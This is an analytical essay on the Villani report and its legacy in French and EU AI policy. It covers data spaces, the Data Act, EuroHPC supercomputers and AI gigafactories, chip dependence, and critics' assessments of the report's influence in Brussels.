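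### Data spaces and the loosening of the rules

In February 2020 the European Commission announced plans for common European data spaces in nine fields, including health, mobility and energy. In a data space, owners can keep their own records and agree on shared rules for formats, permissions and conditions of access, without combining the records in one large database.

Several laws now support this. Since September 2023, the Data Governance Act has barred companies that broker data between others from exploiting the data themselves, which makes them close to a private version of Villani's trusted third party. The Data Act has applied since September 2025. It lets a driver, for example, have a car's data sent to an independent garage, but bars the largest platforms from receiving data this way. This exclusion is a sensible answer to the fear that the internet giants would gain most from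 opening private data. The act also lets public bodies demand private data in exceptional circumstances.

The law is most developed for health data. The regulation creating the European Health Data Space entered into force in March 2025. Researchers and companies will apply to a national body for a permit and analyse records inside a secure system, much like the graded access Villani's team imagined, but most of these provisions apply only from March 2029. The car industry is further ahead in practice. Catena-X, a data network that German companies led, has operated since 2023, but its members mainly exchange information about parts and supply chains rather than the driving scenarios Villani's team wanted them to share.

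In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Developers would find it easier to justify training AI on personal data, and a record would no longer count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person behind it. Registration for data brokers would become voluntary, and public bodies could demand privately held data only in public emergencies. The Commission presented the package as simplification, but it is in tension with Villani's position because it would make data easier to use by relaxing the protection that he thought would persuade people to share.

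### A French supercomputer and a European cloud

The team proposed a French supercomputer designed for AI and reserved for researchers and their business partners on joint projects. It also proposed a separate European AI cloud that would rent out computing and storage to users who needed less. The team thought it wasteful for public bodies to build their own small computing centres.

France acted quickly on the supercomputer. CNRS installed a machine called Jean Zay near Paris in 2019 and has enlarged it several times. In 2022 an international group of researchers used 384 of its GPUs for just under four months to train BLOOM, an open language model that could write in 46 languages. Villani's team had hoped to make this kind of public research possible.

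The European cloud has fared much worse. The experts the team consulted thought only one European company, the French provider OVH, seemed able to compete internationally, so the plan depended heavily on a single supplier. In 2020 France and Germany launched Gaia-X, which set common standards for cloud services instead of building a European cloud, and admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members. Synergy Research Group estimated that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. Amazon, as Villani had told parliament, came to lead the field by buying equipment for its own needs and renting it out, and common standards could not make up for that investment.

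France's Health Data Hub shows that a country can write careful rules for sharing its data and still store that data on a foreign company's computers. The government created the hub in 2019 to open medical records to researchers, and the hub chose Microsoft as its host. The government promised in 2020 to move it within two years, but Microsoft still hosted it in 2025. That June, Microsoft's legal director in France told a Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent.

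### How many GPUs

The team explained that a machine-learning system has two phases. In training, an algorithm searches for the parameters that make the model perform its task best. This takes a great deal of computing, and more GPUs make it faster. In inference, the trained model performs the task, which takes so much less computing that the model can run on a phone.

The team thought that projects needing thousands of GPUs were "quite rare" and concerned a limited field of research, and that the great majority needed dozens, which a cloud could supply. In May 2018, two months after the report, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* showed that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, more than 40 times as many as BLOOM's builders had used two years before. The EU now wants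 sites with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, according to Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

The team's estimate may still be right as a count of projects, since a hospital can adapt an existing model to its own records with a few GPUs. But the rare, very large projects produced the general-purpose models that everyone else now builds on. A policy designed for the typical user would have left Europe dependent on whoever could afford those projects. Inference also now requires more computing than the report described. Producing one answer still takes far less computing than training a model, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people needs large data centres for inference alone.

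### Chips

Even European-owned data centres need chips, and Villani's team admitted that Europe was "neither sovereign nor autonomous" in making components. It was weakest in the advanced processors and memory that AI needs. European companies were strong in sensors but had stopped making advanced digital chips. The team asked how much independence was worth pursuing in an industry where catching up would be so hard.

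Villani's team hoped Europe could avoid the race by designing computers differently. China had built Sunway TaihuLight, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, entirely from Chinese components, using older technology in a new arrangement. The team also liked neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain and keep memory close to calculation. IBM's TrueNorth used 20 milliwatts per square centimetre, 5,000 times less than the 100 watts of a conventional computer. But it could only run networks already trained elsewhere, so it did not help with training, the phase that needs the most computing.

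Europe still has no way around the problem. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20 per cent of world production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission itself expected only 11.7 per cent. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, runs on about 24,000 processors from the American company Nvidia, and the gigafactories' chips will also come from America, Stan writes. Europe does have one strong advantage that the team did not mention. The Americans and Asians depend on Europe too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

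### Running, funded and announced

The supercomputers are the part that works. The EU and participating countries have bought them together since 2018 through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. All its operational machines appear in the November 2026 ranking of the world's 500 fastest, with JUPITER in fifth place, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA, an extension of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, is new to the list. The ranking somewhat overstates Europe's position, because it tests general scientific calculation and companies don't have to enter the clusters on which they train AI. Alice Recoque, based in France, is due in 2027 and will be Europe's second machine to reach a billion billion calculations per second.

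The EU also funds 19 AI factories, which give companies and researchers technical help and computing time on these supercomputers. They come closer than anything else the EU has built to the shared computing Villani proposed for ordinary projects. Some already serve users on existing machines while they wait for new equipment.

The gigafactories are still a plan. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced them in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a programme to raise €200 billion for AI. By June 2025, companies and public bodies had submitted 76 expressions of interest. The EU adopted the legal framework in early 2026 and opened the call for up to seven sites on 30 July, with about €10 billion to come from public budgets and €20 billion from private investors. Andrei Stan (2026) reports in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* that the Commission wants the sites to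 be operating by mid-2028.

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion and hopes to add €4 billion from its next long-term budget. The EU will promise to buy computing time rather than pay for construction. Its purchases will be worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. At the full rate, €1 billion would support about €5.9 billion of equipment. The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion in total, so the committed money could support little more than one complete site, or the first stages of several. The other €4 billion would raise the value of equipment supported to about €29 billion, close to the advertised total, so the plan for seven gigafactories depends on a budget that governments are still negotiating.

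Member states also need to find their share. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, on its Atlantic coast, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In October the Commission extended the 12 November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since bidders for projects of this size have little reason to file early. The next delay is more revealing because it was meant to give governments time to commit funds. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots to 4 February 2027, according to Alina Maria Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

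The five companies in that bid, including Nokia and the Swedish telecoms operator Telia, plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as one gigafactory. This is the kind of European cooperation Villani called for, and it spreads the benefits among several countries. But the distance between the sites makes the largest training runs harder, because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results. Distance affects separate projects and inference much less.

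Private investors will also want customers for the computing time that governments do not buy. The tender allows large foreign cloud companies to be "anchor customers", and Open Future points out that the services they run at a site may escape the sovereignty conditions. Allowing these customers may make sense commercially, because few European companies can promise to rent so much capacity for years. But a site could then open with American chips and American companies as its largest customers, and its owners would depend on those companies for income. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must present a plan, with dates, for finding more users in Europe.

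## What reached EU policy, and how much of it was Villani's

The EU began work on AI policy before Villani had written anything it could adopt. In May 2017 the European Commission reviewed its digital strategy and stressed that Europe should be a leader in AI. Estonia hosted a digital summit that September, the month Villani's mission began. AI had been high on the agenda of the member states' ministers ever since, according to the Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI.

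Villani therefore can't take credit for putting the subject on the EU's agenda. He may still have influenced what the EU did about it, because several people who were about to decide were listening to him in the spring of 2018.

### From Paris to Brussels

Anja Karliczek, the German research minister, and Carlos Moedas, the EU's research commissioner, spoke at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018. Both stressed Europe's importance and its driving role in AI, Cassard reports. Macron then promised more than €1.5 billion over his five-year term, including nearly €400 million for calls for projects and competitions in disruptive innovation.

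Macron followed the report closely. Villani's team had asked for four to six institutes, and Macron announced four or five. He put Inria in charge of coordinating them, a choice that Villani said the report had hinted at. According to a dossier from the French research ministry, the aim was to make France the European leader in AI research, which a country can do without sharing a budget with others.

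Macron's funding pledge was partly a faster version of an older plan. Villani told parliament that a report initiated by Axelle Lemaire, digital minister under the previous government, had foreseen €1.5 billion over about ten years. Macron promised the same sum over five, raising the annual average from about €150 million to €300 million.

On 10 April, twelve days after the Paris event, 24 EU countries and Norway signed the declaration *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels. The remaining EU members, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania, had joined by December. The signatories agreed to strengthen research centres, open more public data and "consider" making AI a priority for research funding, including disruptive innovation, but they promised no money. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), a comment from the German research institute HIIG, describes the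 agreement as informal and hardly noticed, because Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to the US Senate about Facebook on the same day.

The European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 had been €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It wanted public and private investment in the EU to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission's own share was €1.5 billion over three years, the same sum as Macron's but to be spent faster.

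The European Commission published its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* on 7 December 2018. Officials from the Commission, the member states, Norway and Switzerland had prepared it between June and November. The *Coordinated Plan* encouraged every member state to have a national strategy by mid-2019. Only France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and Britain already had one with its own budget.

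### One sentence in Brussels

The Commission mentioned Villani's work once in these documents. In the April strategy, it wrote that France had presented a national strategy "building on the Villani report", then described a German platform for discussing learning systems, a German report on the ethics of automated driving, and Finland's AI strategy. A footnote elsewhere gives Macron's €1.5 billion as an example of national investment. The Commission was describing what France had done and did not credit Villani with any European measure. Neither the April declaration nor the December plan mentions him.

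This silence is weak evidence, because officials often use ideas without naming their source. The timing is better evidence. The news service Agence Europe described the contents of the April strategy in *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* (2018) before it reported on the declaration of 10 April. The Commission therefore had a draft less than two weeks after the Paris event. Its officials may have known the mission's earlier thinking, since Villani had presented interim findings in December 2017, but they had little time to rebuild a strategy around the finished report.

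In Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence*, Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, says the signatures confirmed that the Commission was already concentrating on the right areas: technological capacity, ethics and law, and the effect of AI on jobs and skills.

There is better evidence that France's example mattered. In *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the European Commission introduced the declaration by saying that several countries had already announced national initiatives and now wanted to join forces. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* opens its account of the April strategy with the words "After France". The European affairs committee of the French Sénat later wrote that Villani's report and the plan that followed had put France at the forefront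 of action in Europe. The senators were judging their own country, and France's early start does not prove that others copied it. But a funded French strategy gave other governments a benchmark, and in December the Commission asked all of them to produce their own strategies.

### People who carried ideas

Mounir Mahjoubi, the French minister for digital affairs, was Villani's best personal link to the declaration. He opened the Paris event with Villani on 29 March and signed the declaration for France on 10 April. He could have argued for Villani's ideas in Brussels, but its wording is so general that it is hard to find any of them there.

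The link with Moedas supports Villani's claim less than it seems to, because in one case the argument came from the commissioner. Moedas had told the French that people elsewhere had long mocked Europe for tying weights to its own feet with data protection, and that the Facebook scandal was changing their minds. Villani repeated this in the Assemblée nationale hearing.

On 29 March Macron called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which independent experts would assess the technology for the whole world. In its detailed December plan, the European Commission noted that "some Member States" were proposing an intergovernmental process similar to the climate panel. It did not name them, but France was very probably among them. However, Villani presented the idea to parliament as part of the president's speech, whereas his own report had recommended an independent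 national ethics committee.

### Ideas with more than one source

Several EU measures from 2018 look like Villani's proposals. The Commission planned to spend €50 million in 2020 on networks of AI research centres. It promised a support centre that would draft model contracts for companies sharing data, close to the role his team wanted the state to play. It proposed up to €1 billion for a common European data space after 2020, and it was already working with member states on shared supercomputers.

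Most of these had other origins. Before April 2018, the Commission had launched the supercomputer programme and research on the brain-like chips that Villani's team admired. It was already piloting the European Innovation Council, with €2.7 billion for 2018 to 2020. By its own account, it had spent 15 years opening up public data. Researchers were organising their own networks, ELLIS and CLAIRE, while officials negotiated the December plan. Macron had called for a disruptive innovation agency when Villani's mission had barely begun. People facing the same American and Chinese lead, and often talking to the same experts, could easily have arrived at the same proposals.

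Access to private data is a more promising case. Villani's team wanted governments to open some of it case by case. PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018), a short news item, reports that Macron took this up at the Paris event, where he said he hoped to start a debate across Europe on access to very large private databases in the general interest. It also says his proposals drew on Villani. The Data Act now gives public bodies a limited right to obtain privately held data. The idea could plausibly have passed from Villani through Macron to Brussels, but so many governments, companies and members of the European Parliament shaped the law that no one can credit the idea to one report.

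Villani's team distrusted trade agreements that would let data leave Europe freely, whereas the Commission promised in December to remain open to international data flows, within its privacy rules and in line with free trade agreements. The word "sovereignty" does not appear in the April strategy, which is mainly about competitiveness and values. In it, the Commission warned that Europe might become "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere", a milder version of the warning about a digital colony. In December it went a little further and said that joint investment would help Europe establish its "strategic autonomy in AI".

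The Commission also spread its money more widely than Villani would have. It proposed up to €900 million after 2020 for Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that help small companies and public bodies use AI, and wanted them in every member state. Villani had hoped to begin with France and Germany and build up strong research institutes. The Commission needs the agreement of more than two dozen governments, so even officials who agreed with him about the problem would have had trouble favouring two of them.

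Villani's influence was therefore strong in France and modest in Brussels. Even in France it is hard to separate his ideas from the government's. He told parliament that extending the mission from four months to six had let his team work quite closely with ministers before Macron announced the strategy. The government probably adopted so much of the report partly because it had helped prepare it.

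### A French plan with a European title

Olivier Ezratty, who writes about technology, published a long review, *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, on Opinions Libres within days of the report's launch. He counted 135 proposals and judged that 113 concerned the use of AI and the market for it in France. Only 22 extended beyond the country by his count, although the report was subtitled as a French and European strategy.

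Ezratty thought that Villani's team had stated European ambitions without working them out. He compared them to Quaero, a 2005 Franco-German search engine project that, in his account, became a patchwork of grants to dozens of organisations with no common product. He found the proposed robotics alliance equally undeveloped, because it rested on a European research project with only one French laboratory. He also noted that the shareholders of DFKI, the German centre that Villani's team wanted as a partner, included Google and Microsoft as well as SAP, BMW and Daimler. A European network built around such centres would have included the American companies from the start.

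Ezratty's most damaging point was that Europe is too fragmented to serve as a home market. He shared Villani's premise that France alone is too small a market to produce a world leader in digital technology, but he wanted the state to help French companies sell abroad, above all in the United States. Villani's team wanted to expand the state's role as a buyer of AI, which Ezratty regarded as a dangerous trap for start-ups.

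The count of 113 is less damning than it seems, because researchers' pay, school courses and hospital records are largely national matters, and a report for the French prime minister had to include measures he could take. The European proposals' lack of detail compared with the French ones is a stronger criticism. Villani's team worked out how a company could join a 3IA institute, but left open what form the European network would take.

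Ezratty also found many of the proposals familiar, especially those on organising research, turning it into products and using public purchasing. Cassard confirms that the report drew together earlier French work, including Lemaire's plan, a parliamentary report of March 2017, and studies by the data protection authority and the government's policy institute. The mission also heard about 450 people and received 1,600 people's contributions to a public consultation. Claude de Ganay, who had co-written the parliamentary report, was pleased to see his work continued. Repeating good proposals that nobody has carried out is sensible, but it means that ideas shared by the report and EU policy may be older than Villani's mission.

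Ezratty blamed the method for the lack of surprises. Witnesses came in groups of five to 20, for sessions of about two hours, and each had five or ten minutes to speak. Researchers and investors each defended their own field, so the result tended towards an average of what everyone already wanted. He made an exception for the disruptive innovation agency, which he thought made some sense and attributed to JEDI.

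### Ethics and business

Antoine Petit, the head of CNRS, made the best-known objection on stage at the Collège de France. He warned that France should not become a "specialist in AI ethics while the United States and China do business", as Besse, Garivier and colleagues (2018) quote him in *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*. Opinions Libres gives slightly different wording and reports loud applause. Ezratty feared that France would end up with neither the ethics nor the business, because a country without leading companies has to use products that reflect other people's ethics.

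Besse and colleagues, a group of researchers in Toulouse, objected to the ethics chapter on other grounds. They suggested that Villani's team had overlooked existing research on how to measure and reduce discrimination by algorithms, and they asked whether the team had neglected the quality of the decisions themselves. This is a fair question, since an algorithm can treat two groups equally by making mistakes about both at the same rate, even if that rate is high.

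Villani believed that ethics could help business. He told parliament that Canada had ranked ethics and working for the common good high among its values, and that this had attracted investors. The Commission made the same argument in April, when it wrote that Europe's values-based approach created a competitive edge.

Five years later Petit's warning looked better founded. Bianchini and Ancona, in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), wrote that Europe's strategy had so far been more effective in legislation than in investment. They put American private investment in AI at $249 billion and Germany's, the largest in the EU, at $7 billion. Only 11 per cent of European companies outside the technology sector used AI, and the projected share for 2030 was 20 per cent, against a target of 75 per cent.

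Bianchini and Ancona thought the EU was close to its goal of €20 billion a year in public and private investment. This had not closed the gap, partly because the United States was investing so much more and partly because Europeans spent their money separately. Member states had agreed in the December 2018 plan to monitor progress every year, but Bianchini and Ancona found the monitoring of national investment still inadequate. More money alone had not fixed this lack of coordination, which Villani had pointed to in 2018 when he asked Europeans to pool their efforts.

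None of this shows that attention to ethics caused the shortage of business. Bianchini and Ancona blamed complicated rules, but also cautious banks, an unfinished single market and the loss of researchers to America, all of which Europe could have had even with fewer rules.

### Why the report gave no costs

At the April hearing Marie-Noëlle Battistel, a member of parliament, asked Villani for a timetable and the cost of his proposals. He answered that his team had deliberately left out the amounts. They had made many calculations, using international comparisons, individual measures, whole sectors and the value that AI might add. But an AI policy includes research, infrastructure, training, transport and defence, and the sums differ enormously. Adding them up, he said, would have meant adding "cabbages to carrots" and would have hidden how complicated the spending was. Some measures were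 more urgent than others, and the costs could be spread over time.

This is a good reason not to publish a total, but the team should still have published the separate figures to show how much the proposals differed in size. It had done the calculations, so it could have given a range for each main proposal, such as a 3IA institute or the supercomputer.

Nobody could check whether Macron's €1.5 billion was enough. Villani said that the sum covered research, defence and some industrial development, and that money for training might follow. Opinions Libres also raised the concern that the money would probably come from a €10 billion innovation fund that the government had already announced, which was meant to yield about €300 million a year. Cassard's account supports this for the nearly €400 million set aside for projects and competitions, but Cassard doesn't say where the rest came from.

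The missing cost figures mattered even more at the European level. A French minister could settle the cost of an institute later with the finance ministry. If France asked a German or Italian minister to join a common network, that minister would first want to know the price and each country's share. Villani's team could have started that negotiation with even a rough estimate.

### When to rely on foreign suppliers

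In April 2018, a member of the public also asked Villani how France could share AI openly and keep its digital sovereignty. He replied that access to data did not have to be all or nothing, and that a government could, for example, give European companies or public bodies more access than others. But he added that where a vital interest was at stake, it would be "criminal" to prevent a foreign company from developing a potentially revolutionary application.

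With this he accepted much of the case for relying on allied suppliers. A patient with cancer gains more from a good American diagnostic system now than from a French one in ten years. A government that spends money reproducing what an ally already sells also has less to spend on fields where its own companies might lead. In his review, Ezratty expected the French supercomputer to use American processors and to be out of date on the day it opened, so building it at home would not remove the dependence.

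The weakness of this case is that it depends on the ally continuing to sell. A friendly government can change its policy, and a company can raise its prices once its customers have no alternative. The danger is greatest for services that are hard to replace, such as the cloud platform that holds a hospital network's records, and much smaller for a translation program that an office could replace in a week.

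A government that took both sides seriously would therefore buy from allies where it could easily switch suppliers, and pay for European capacity where it could not. Villani's graded access to data follows similar reasoning. He did not draw up a comparable list for chips, cloud services and AI models, where European governments would have to decide which kinds of dependence are worth paying to end.
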